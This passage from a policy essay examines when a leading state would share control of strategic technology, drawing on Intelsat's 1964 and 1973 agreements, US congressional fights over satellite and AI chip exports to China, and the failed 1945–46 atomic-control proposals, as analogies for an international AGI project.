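The United States could block any decision, but on the most important matters it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes besides its own. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. If a decision on the budget, contracts or launches had not been settled after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and the United States could then overrule Europe with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

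All the parties expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted these terms because the United States promised to negotiate new ones later, when Europe would be in a stronger position. The Americans tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Negotiations for the definitive agreements began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
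|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 61% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40%, however much it used the system |
| Management | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

The United States could have blocked the new agreement. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), approval required two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the shares, and the United States alone held more than half. Europe was still well behind. It got its first communications satellite in 1974 and its first launcher in 1979. So the United States kept its promise before its partners had caught up, which is some evidence that a leader can bind itself when the stakes are moderate.

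However, the United States made almost the opposite trade to the one Ikenberry describes in *After Victory*, in which the leader gives up some control early to keep its advantages for longer. The United States kept control early and promised to give it up later, because it thought the first decisions mattered most. It wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and need only simple ground stations, so they suited poor countries and the American armed forces. By 1969, while the United States still had its majority, such satellites covered the whole world.

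The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so it had little need for an international network. The Americans had also avoided negotiating through the United Nations, partly because they feared Soviet delays. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik, which remained small. Intelsat therefore shows how a leader can share control with weaker, friendly states to compete with a rival, but not that the rival would accept such an arrangement.

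### What the comparison with AI leaves out

Forethought uses Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically valuable intellectual work. The United States would lead the project and make most everyday decisions, while its partners would have a real say in a few important ones. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as unfinished work that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

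Forethought acknowledges several differences between AGI and satellites. AGI would have far more important military uses, and the armed forces in the 1960s could build separate satellite systems for their secrets. Private companies own nearly all of the leading AI models and chips, so a government would have to bring those companies into the project. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. This dependence gives the allies more bargaining power but could slow negotiations.

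Dependence on partners also affects how much the leader would lose by leaving. A global satellite network needs ground stations around the world, so the United States would have damaged its own system by driving its partners away. But an AI model can run entirely in American data centres. The allies' control over chip production would make leaving harmful to the United States for a while, but much less so once it had enough chips to finish the project.

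Forethought thinks a project limited to a few close allies would be easier to set up, though it accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. A project without China might make American promises to allies more believable but still leave China facing a stronger opponent. As a member, China would find the interim arrangement hard to accept, since the United States would keep control in the years when China fears American control most. Europe could wait for better terms in 1973 because nobody expected the United States to use its satellites to make the later negotiations pointless.

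### When the leader has a reason to settle

Binding appeals to the leader only if the leader expects to decline and is still strong enough to set terms. In the two-period example, a leader that waits until its chance of winning is 50 per cent can get at most 60 in the second period, and an even split would give it 50. If it settles early, it can secure the 60 because it still has something to give up in the first period.

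If the lead is growing, this reason disappears. Suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise from 80 to 90 per cent. After the losses from competing, it would get 70 now and 80 later, so a 60–40 division would leave it 10 worse off now and 20 worse off later. A fixed share of 76 would leave it slightly better off over the two periods, because it would avoid those losses. But in the second period it could get 80 instead of 76 by breaking the agreement, and the laggard knows this in advance.

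AI that speeds up AI research could produce this situation through compounding returns, but only if the leader gains an advantage that the laggard cannot soon copy and that the leader expects to keep throughout the period it is planning for. Forethought considers an extreme case, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. Voting rules could restrain such a leader only if other members still had some physical control over the project.

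The leader doesn't have to be certain its lead will grow. Suppose it thinks its later chance of winning will be either 90 or 50 per cent. If it values both periods equally and expects to keep its word, it should accept the 60–40 division only if it thinks its lead is less than 25 per cent likely to grow.

Even a leader that is pulling away can have a reason to settle if the race is dangerous. If competing reduced each side's payoff by 30 instead of 10 each time, the growing leader would get only 50 now and 60 later. It would gain from a 60–40 division now and have no reason to break it later. Evidence that a race could end in catastrophe for both countries might therefore do more to encourage an agreement than evidence that China is catching up.

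In 1964 the Americans and Europeans agreed about where the technology was heading, which made it easier to exchange control now for control later. American and Chinese officials have no such agreement about AI. It might take a clear Chinese success, such as a breakthrough in chipmaking, to convince an American government that its lead was shrinking, and by then the government would have less to offer.

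## How domestic politics punishes sharing with an adversary

Even a leading state with good reason to settle has to get the deal past its voters and legislators. They may reject terms that would make the country safer, and a rival that foresees this has less reason to negotiate.

### Who objects to sharing

Many voters judge a deal by comparing the two sides' shares. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager described to American adults a dispute with Russia over resource-rich Arctic territory. Respondents rewarded a president who secured an equal split, and they preferred taking a risk to accepting a smaller share. Voters in the leading state might want more than half of AI capability, because an equal split would mean giving up the lead.

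Opposition politicians can gain by making their opponents look weak, even when voters don't want the tougher policy. In 1960 fewer than a quarter of Americans supported higher defence spending, but John F. Kennedy promised it. *Issue Image Tradeoffs* (Friedman, 2022) uses campaign documents to show that Kennedy's advisers thought the promise would make him look strong and Richard Nixon complacent. Either party can use this tactic. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Senate Democrats held a news conference to put pressure on Trump (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

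Advisers feel some of the same pressure. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, mostly at think tanks. About 22 per cent said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China, usually more hawkish ones. Asking half of the respondents for their names didn't make answers more confrontational on average, but it did among people who had reported pressure. Only 6 per cent of those contacted completed the survey, so the true proportions could be quite different. If the pattern is real, presidents hear fewer arguments for sharing than their advisers privately accept.

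AI developers and chipmakers have different interests in sharing technology with China. If the government traded a developer's training methods for Chinese restraint, the developer would lose valuable secrets and get nothing from China in return. A chipmaker is paid for every chip it sells there. Chip sales therefore have a rich company arguing for them, while sharing know-how would have mostly opponents, even though chips may help China more.

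Congress can refuse to approve a treaty, withhold money or forbid a transfer by law. It forbade transfers in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most atomic cooperation even with Britain.

### Negotiating at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A head of government bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another. Putnam uses the term *win-set* for all the agreements that would win approval at home. A deal has to be in both countries' win-sets.

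In the earlier example of a prize worth 100, the leader would accept any share of at least 70, and the laggard would concede up to 90. Suppose the leader's legislature demands more than its government does, and the negotiators settle halfway between the limits.

| Smallest share the legislature will approve | Deals still possible | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70–90 | 80 |
| 80 | 80–90 | 85 |
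| 88 | 88–90 | 89 |
| 92 | None | They race, and the leader expects 70 |

A narrow win-set can therefore strengthen a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature would reject anything less. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators. But if the legislature's demand rises from 88 to 92, the leader loses the whole deal.

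The two governments may also misjudge what a legislature will accept. Putnam uses the term *involuntary defection* for cases where a government breaks a promise because it can't get approval at home. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The risk of involuntary defection adds to the distrust between rivals, because a laggard that believes an American president is sincere still has to judge whether the president can keep the promise. A government that no longer wants to keep a promise can also break it and blame its legislature.

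The win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, shrinks when people think they would lose little without an agreement. Voters who don't expect an AI race to end badly will see no reason to sacrifice anything for restraint. Approval rules matter too, since 34 of the 100 US senators can block a treaty. Publicity often brings in people who care less about what happens if talks fail, which is why diplomats like secrecy. But secrecy is risky when the deal involves technology, because a leaked plan to help a rival would look like a scandal.

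### Can hawks share more cheaply?

Richard Nixon's 1972 trip to China gave rise to the idea that only a leader with a tough reputation can make peace with an enemy. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In one experiment, described in Mattes and Weeks (2018), 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary president in 2027 facing a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether the president was known as a hawk or a dove, and whether he kept the existing policy or withdrew troops and cancelled exercises.

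Withdrawing raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and by 12 for a hawkish one. When respondents then learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, the dove more severely. When they learned that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. Respondents thought a conciliatory policy was more likely to be in the national interest when it came from a hawk.

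The result probably applies less strongly to sharing technology, because a president can send troops back to the Arctic if China takes advantage but can't take back know-how. Even a hawk might lose more than 12 points for sharing technology.

A hawk also has to persuade the other country. In two American experiments in 2021, about 4,600 people read that a Russian leader had closed military bases in the Arctic, and said whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States was stronger there, about 30 per cent supported reciprocating a small gesture by a hawk, compared with 46 per cent for a dove. Respondents doubted the hawk's sincerity. When a small gesture would still leave Russia stronger, only 18 per cent wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference. A gesture large enough to reverse the balance raised support to 44 per cent. If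 people in a lagging country think the same way, small concessions from the leading country won't make restraint popular there.

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that doves can make arms deals with an adversary but have to make larger concessions at home to get them approved. In their model, most legislators can't judge whether an arms treaty is safe, so they follow better-informed colleagues, who are often hawks. A dovish president can win those colleagues over with concessions on other matters. Barack Obama got the New START treaty through the Senate in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter nearly won approval for the SALT II arms treaty by offering higher defence spending, but then a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

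A president who wanted to share AI technology might have to offer hawks more money for military AI or tighter chip controls. China would see those measures too, and they could cancel much of the reassurance that sharing was meant to give.

### Satellites, rockets and the Cox Report

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after lift-off. Insurers wanted an outside review of the failure, and engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, took part. Their findings reached the Chinese without the required government approval. Knowledge that makes a satellite launcher more reliable can also improve a missile.

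The affair became a political scandal in 1998, after newspapers reported a criminal investigation. President Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the more business-friendly Commerce Department, and Loral's chairman was a major donor to Clinton's party. The House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate.

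In October 1998, before the committee had finished, Congress passed a defence law that returned satellites to the State Department's list of munitions from March 1999. The public version of the Cox Report, released in May 1999, concluded that the companies' help had improved Chinese rockets and that China had stolen secret information on American nuclear warheads. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the report later that year for errors and unsupported conclusions, but the stricter rules remained in force.

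The rules, which resulted from a few engineers' advice on one failed launch, ended launches of American-made satellites on Chinese rockets. They also made it harder to sell satellites and parts to allies, and a European manufacturer began offering satellites that China could launch because they contained no American parts. In January 2013 a new law allowed looser rules for other countries but kept the ban on exports to China, so the restrictions on China outlasted three presidents' terms.

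### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a clause to a spending law in April 2011. The clause barred NASA and the White House science office from using public money to work directly with China or Chinese companies unless Congress specifically allowed it. Wolf cited espionage and China's human rights record.

The White House science office held talks with Chinese officials the following month anyway. The administration argued that Congress couldn't restrict the president's diplomacy in this way, but Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets, and some American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf said NASA had misread his clause, which doesn't cover multinational meetings, and the agency reversed its decision.

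Congress has renewed the restriction every year. Later versions let NASA cooperate if it first certifies that this won't give China sensitive technology. In 2023 NASA used this exception to let American scientists it funds ask China for access to Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back. China still built its own space station, so it is unclear how much the amendment slowed its space programme.

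### The fight over Nvidia's chips

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the government.

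Many in Trump's own party objected. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, despite White House opposition. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the committee's version would have let Congress block a sale through a joint resolution, much as it can with weapons exports. That power is limited because the president can veto such a resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

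By July, supporters were trying to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this an escalation of the technology rivalry. A scandal helped the supporters in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. The House Speaker then spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026).

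The table shows the position in early December 2026 and draws mainly on Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on AI chips | Removed from the defence bill in 2025 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales to China of Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
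| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported chips | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Match Act | Press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment, then extend American controls abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad | Separate bill, but the AI Overwatch Act has provisions with a similar aim |

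Nvidia had led the campaign against the GAIN AI Act, with White House support. Company lobbying can therefore defeat a popular restriction, at least for a while. The dispute was also over a commercial sale, for which China had promised no restraint, so it doesn't show how Congress would treat a transfer made in return for a security benefit to the United States.

Members of Congress used large defence or spending bills to advance the satellite rules, the Wolf Amendment and the proposed chip controls. A president would have to veto the whole bill to block one clause, so opponents of sharing can often win without a separate vote on China policy.

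### How elections shorten a promise

A new president can cancel what the last one agreed to. Trump's chip sales, for example, reversed restrictions from the Biden years, as MS NOW's *Bucking Trump, House committee OKs bill to check sales of AI chips* points out. A laggard that has to hold back for many years will therefore trust the leader's promise less.

Suppose the leader promises 12 yearly deliveries of technology, and each presidential election has an even chance of producing a government that stops them for good. If the two states sign just after an election, the laggard can count on the first four deliveries, has an even chance of getting the next four and a one-in-four chance of getting the last four, so it should expect seven on average. If they sign just before an election, it should expect only three and a half. The laggard could ask for more at the start, but the leader would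 then have less to withhold if the laggard cheated.

A law or treaty would make a promise to share technology harder to break, but it needs votes that an unpopular deal may not get. Restrictions last more easily, because a president can usually end sharing without Congress but needs Congress to lift a legal ban. China therefore has reason to expect an American promise to share to last less long than a decision to withhold.

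### What has made cooperation easier to sell

The American public is more open to cooperation with China than these fights suggest. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about 2,000 Americans whether the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. They also asked whether it should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind. Many people agreed with both. The first question comes close to describing sharing, but its wording presents a race as dangerous, which makes agreement more likely. The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

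Voters may not follow the details closely. Just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty, although 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. Respected senators and military leaders probably matter more than voters for a technical agreement, and they are easier to brief on how inspections would work.

In Trager and Vavreck's experiments, reported in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, presidents got higher approval when a foreign state made a concession than after any other outcome. A president could therefore defend sharing more easily if China first made a concession that voters could see, such as opening a data centre to inspectors.

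A deal can also help people at home win a policy they already wanted. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and Carter promised to let American oil prices rise. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already favoured the policy that foreigners were demanding, and that foreign pressure helped it win. In AI, American officials who want stricter safety rules for American companies could use a Chinese promise to adopt the same rules. Their opponents could then no longer argue that the rules would only help China.

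## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

In September 1945, President Truman's cabinet debated whether to offer the Soviet Union a partnership in atomic energy. Most Americans at the time wanted to keep the bomb secret. Only the United States had it, and many senior officials expected other countries to build one within a few years. The theory of institutional binding holds that a leader in that position should trade part of its lead for rules that will last longer than the lead. Some of Truman's advisers reached the same conclusion, and in 1946 the United States formally proposed such a trade. The two governments never agreed on terms, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

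### Stimson's proposal to approach Moscow

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war who oversaw the bomb project, told Truman in April 1945 that it was "practically certain" that the United States could not remain the only power able to build the bomb (Stimson 1945). In July, he still doubted that sharing would be safe until the Soviet Union became freer at home. By September he had dropped that condition. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he argued that Moscow would so resent any demand for internal change that change would become less likely.

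Stimson proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, make a direct offer to the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if the other two countries agreed to do the same, and would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. He was mainly offering restraint rather than know-how, though the three countries might later exchange discoveries about commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

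He expected the Soviet Union to master production in four to 20 years, but thought the date mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner by then. He admitted his approach gambled on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb "a little sooner". But he thought it more dangerous to keep negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", because this would make the Soviet Union work harder on its own bomb and might ruin any later chance of an agreement.

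Stimson didn't explain how anyone would check compliance with his plan or what would happen after a breach. A joint halt would also have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the United States kept the knowledge and factories to make more bombs, so Moscow would have had good reason to ask for more than a halt.

### The cabinet debate

Stimson presented his proposal on 21 September, his last day in office. The minutes, in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), are brief but record most people's positions. Six people simply agreed with Stimson, including Dean Acheson from the State Department and Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, said that science could not be restrained. Abe Fortas of the Interior Department argued that secrecy would hold back the industrial use of atomic energy, and that such use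 would eventually reveal the secret anyway.

Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, led the opposition. He asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing. He recalled that it had scrapped warships after the First World War and then grown complacent until Japan attacked. The attorney general and the agriculture secretary sided with him. Three others wanted more time. One of them, John Snyder, suggested using the issue to test how far the United States could rely on other countries to cooperate.

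By this count, Stimson had more supporters than opponents. But OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic in its history of the project. It notes that the discussion was mostly about sharing information, although the core of Stimson's proposal was a direct approach to Moscow. Some of those present thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb itself. Truman had to point out that he was considering an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial methods.

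The public got an even less accurate account the next day, when the New York Times reported that the cabinet had considered a plan by Wallace to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. The N.Z. Press Association relayed the report in *Atomic Bomb Secret*.

The supporters proposed something much more modest. Patterson noted in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that Stimson's recommendations did not include revealing how to produce the weapon. In his own memorandum, Acheson recommended a gradual exchange of scientific information and a mutual halt to weapons work, with inspection. He added that the United States need not disclose much in the first approach beyond what it had already published.

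Truman told Stimson he agreed, but didn't act on the plan. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements and named Britain and Canada, not the Soviet Union, as the countries he would talk to first. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details of the bomb.

### Four years or twenty

If the theory is right, officials who expected a short monopoly should have been the most eager to trade it away. The table compares officials' estimates of how long the monopoly would last with their positions on trading it. It draws mainly on Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, and Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Vannevar Bush and James Conant ran much of American wartime science, and General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project.

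| Who | Estimate | Position on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, 1944 | Others could catch up within four years | Share the science, keep manufacturing and military details secret |
| Stimson and Patterson, September 1945 | Four to 20 years | Approach Moscow directly |
| Groves, from November 1945 | Usually 20 years | Keep making bombs until there is an enforceable agreement |
| Truman | The Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement | Seek international control, keep engineering details secret |

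The pattern fits the theory only loosely. Patterson accepted that the monopoly might last 20 years, as Groves believed, and still wanted a deal. He differed from Groves partly in how far ahead he looked, since he wanted to secure peace "not merely for the next ten or twenty years". If an official gives each year 90 per cent as much weight as the year before, a 20-year monopoly covers 88 per cent of the total weight he gives the future, so he has little reason to make concessions for the sake of later years. If he gives each year 98 per cent as much weight, the same monopoly covers only 33 per cent.

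Groves based his estimate largely on what American manufacturers told him about Soviet industry. A DuPont official said that Soviet workers had let machinery "pound itself to death" at a plant the company built in Moscow. But the most senior manufacturers were less dismissive when they spoke to the government's Interim Committee on 1 June 1945. The president of DuPont thought the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant if it had the basic plans. The committee concluded from the meeting that the American lead in production facilities was three to ten years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves left the meeting more confident in his own, much longer estimate.

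Groves also believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the rest. He kept the purchases secret, so outsiders didn't know about his assumption and could not challenge it. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore, but secrecy rules kept them from pressing the point.

Neither the scientists nor Groves had good information about Soviet progress. American intelligence agencies estimated that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the earliest date in Stimson's range.

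James Byrnes, the secretary of state, also changed his position, but he did so because the monopoly had brought him less influence than he had hoped. State Department minutes from October 1945 record that he had opposed early talks and felt closest to Groves's views. In September he had gone to a meeting of foreign ministers in London expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union more cooperative. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and the talks achieved little. Within weeks Byrnes was willing to support a plan for international control. Nothing suggests that he now expected the monopoly to end sooner.

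Officials' overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last made them slow to share, and it may also have reduced the temptation to attack. In the earlier model of preventive war, suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning now and expects it to fall to 50 per cent once the laggard has the bomb. With the same costs of war and weight on the future as before, the leader attacks at once if it expects the fall within six years, but not if it expects the fall to be at least seven years away. Officials also had other reasons not to attack, since preventive war was unpopular and the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946.

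### An international authority to own the dangerous work

In November 1945 Byrnes asked Bush for a plan, and Bush proposed three stages. Countries would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information under an inspection system, and finally agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The United States, Britain and Canada endorsed the idea, and in December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

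Bush's plan depended on inspection, and Byrnes doubted that the Soviet Union would allow it. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he argued that American representatives could hardly move around Romania and Bulgaria, so inspecting the Soviet Union would be even harder.

A committee under Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, tried to get round this problem. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which appeared in March 1946. It concluded that inspecting national programmes would never be enough, because the same materials and plants could serve both peaceful and military purposes. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity, from mining to producing bomb material.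 Countries could still run power stations on fuel the authority supplied.

This would have made cheating easier to recognise. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have plants of their own.

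The United States would transfer its materials, factories and knowledge in phases. Other governments would need some theoretical knowledge to discuss the plan, and the authority would need more knowledge as it took over mines and then factories. The United States would share the most sensitive knowledge late in the process. Until the authority existed, it would continue its own atomic work.

The report relied on Oppenheimer's hope that developers could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that it would work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Other scientists soon questioned this idea, and it turned out to be wrong. The report also avoided the question of whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or given to the United Nations.

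### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko asked for

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, mainly because Congress and conservatives trusted him. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the idea of an international authority but made several changes. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different plan.

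| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | The authority, including all mining and refining | The authority, with mining and refining left to private industry | Governments, which promise not to make bombs |
| What comes first | Setting up the authority | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban, with all bombs destroyed within three months |
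| Response to a breach | Early warning, with no automatic punishment | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own law |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Left open | Removed for atomic matters | Kept |

Baruch wanted punishment because he thought a treaty without it would be worthless. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had relied on openness and cooperation instead. Removing the veto would have prevented the Soviet Union from blocking punishment of itself or its allies, at a time when the United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations.

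The veto became the main subject of public dispute, but critics including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. They argued that if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war or start building bombs without asking the Security Council, and that abolishing the veto would not make them any more willing to fight.

The order of the steps mattered much more. Wallace compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, information about its uranium supplies and about the state of its research. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue playing. The information would also have helped American planners choose targets, and the Soviet Union could not have taken it back.

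Gromyko's plan reversed the order and put the risk on the United States, which would have to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building its own. This concession would have been easier to reverse than the Soviet one, since American scientists would still know how to make bombs. In November 1945 Groves and Bush had suggested another reversible step, but the United States never tried it. They proposed, as a sign of good faith, storing bomb material in a form that could not go into weapons "without a period of preparation".

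Secrecy probably made the bombs seem harder to give up than they were. According to the Truman Library, Truman told his cabinet that he did not know how many bombs the country had. In January 1946, war planners calculated that it needed 196. When Truman learned the real number in 1947, he was shocked at how small it was.

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a refusal.

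### What the public and Congress would accept

In polls in September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans and more than 90 per cent of members of Congress opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries. Yet about 90 per cent of the public thought other countries would soon have the bomb anyway, which was a reason to trade the secret early. People were asked about sharing the secret, however, so the results don't show how many would have traded it for something in return.

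Poll answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In October, 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs, but only 17 per cent supported international control through the UN Security Council. Many people also believed there was a single "atomic secret", something like a formula that a spy could copy down. Scientists had little success explaining that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was industrial.

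In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic information in Canada and the United States. The story had begun with Igor Gouzenko, a clerk who defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. The reports greatly reduced support for international control and strengthened those who wanted the military to run the American programme. Groves may have leaked the story, although some historians suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves later said the spying had not been very important.

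While Baruch was still negotiating, Congress wrote into law the American position that safeguards must come before sharing knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission but prohibited exchanging information with other countries, even about industrial uses, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty could override the ban, but it too would need approval from Congress or the Senate.

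The ban covered Britain, which had halted its own bomb programme during the war and sent its scientists to join the American one. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that cooperation would continue after the war, but they kept the agreement so secret that after Roosevelt died, American officials had to ask the British for a copy. Most of Congress did not know about it, and Truman disregarded it. Britain restarted its programme and tested a bomb in 1952, six years before full cooperation resumed. After the United States broke its promise to its closest ally, the Soviet Union had little reason to expect better treatment.

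### Why there was no deal

The historians David Holloway, Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov emphasise Stalin's determination to have a bomb. He committed himself fully to the programme after Hiroshima, before the United States had proposed anything. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Stalin's determination is the best-supported explanation for the failure of any plan that required the Soviet Union to do without the bomb. It is a weaker objection to Stimson's proposal, because Stimson expected a Soviet bomb and mainly wanted better relations by the time it arrived.

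Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give more weight to the difficulty of moving from an American monopoly to international control. Every order of steps left one country exposed for a while, and neither trusted the other enough to accept that. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a mortal threat. The Baruch and Gromyko plans illustrate this commitment problem. But by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, so it is doubtful that they still wanted a deal, and the commitment problem may not be what prevented one.

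Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* and Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* show how far American officials overestimated their monopoly. This mistake helps explain why Baruch was in no hurry and offered so little at the start. But an accurate estimate may not have led to sharing. When the Soviet test proved Groves wrong, the United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

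Other historians concentrate on American politics. Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, described in *The Scorpion and the Tarantula* how Byrnes offended powerful senators by leaving them out of his plans in 1945. Michael Hogan has written about how security fears strengthened the military's supporters. Shane Maddock raises the possibility that Baruch designed his plan for propaganda. Domestic pressure made the American terms harsher. Whether gentler terms would have succeeded depends again on Stalin.

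Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes to prevent an agreement, so removing one would probably have changed nothing. With a single case, nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The failure of Baruch's public plan is also weak evidence of how the private, direct offer that Stimson wanted would have fared, because Truman never made it.

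The United States also never tested how the Soviet Union would respond to an offer of useful knowledge in return for restraint. It did publish some useful knowledge without asking for anything in return when it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had developed the bomb, in August 1945. Groves supported the release because he wanted to justify the cost of the project and mark out what scientists could safely discuss, and he thought the report would be of little use to Moscow. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

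## Cases in which leaders did transfer strategic technology

The United States never offered the Soviet Union atomic knowledge in return for restraint, but other governments have given the technology behind nuclear weapons to other states, mostly friendly ones.

### Who has helped other states towards the bomb

For *Importing the Bomb*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig collected cases of three kinds of sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing or building nuclear weapons, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help building plants that could produce it. He left out research reactors, power stations and scientific exchanges, which are the civil help that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises. He required at least two sources to confirm each case.

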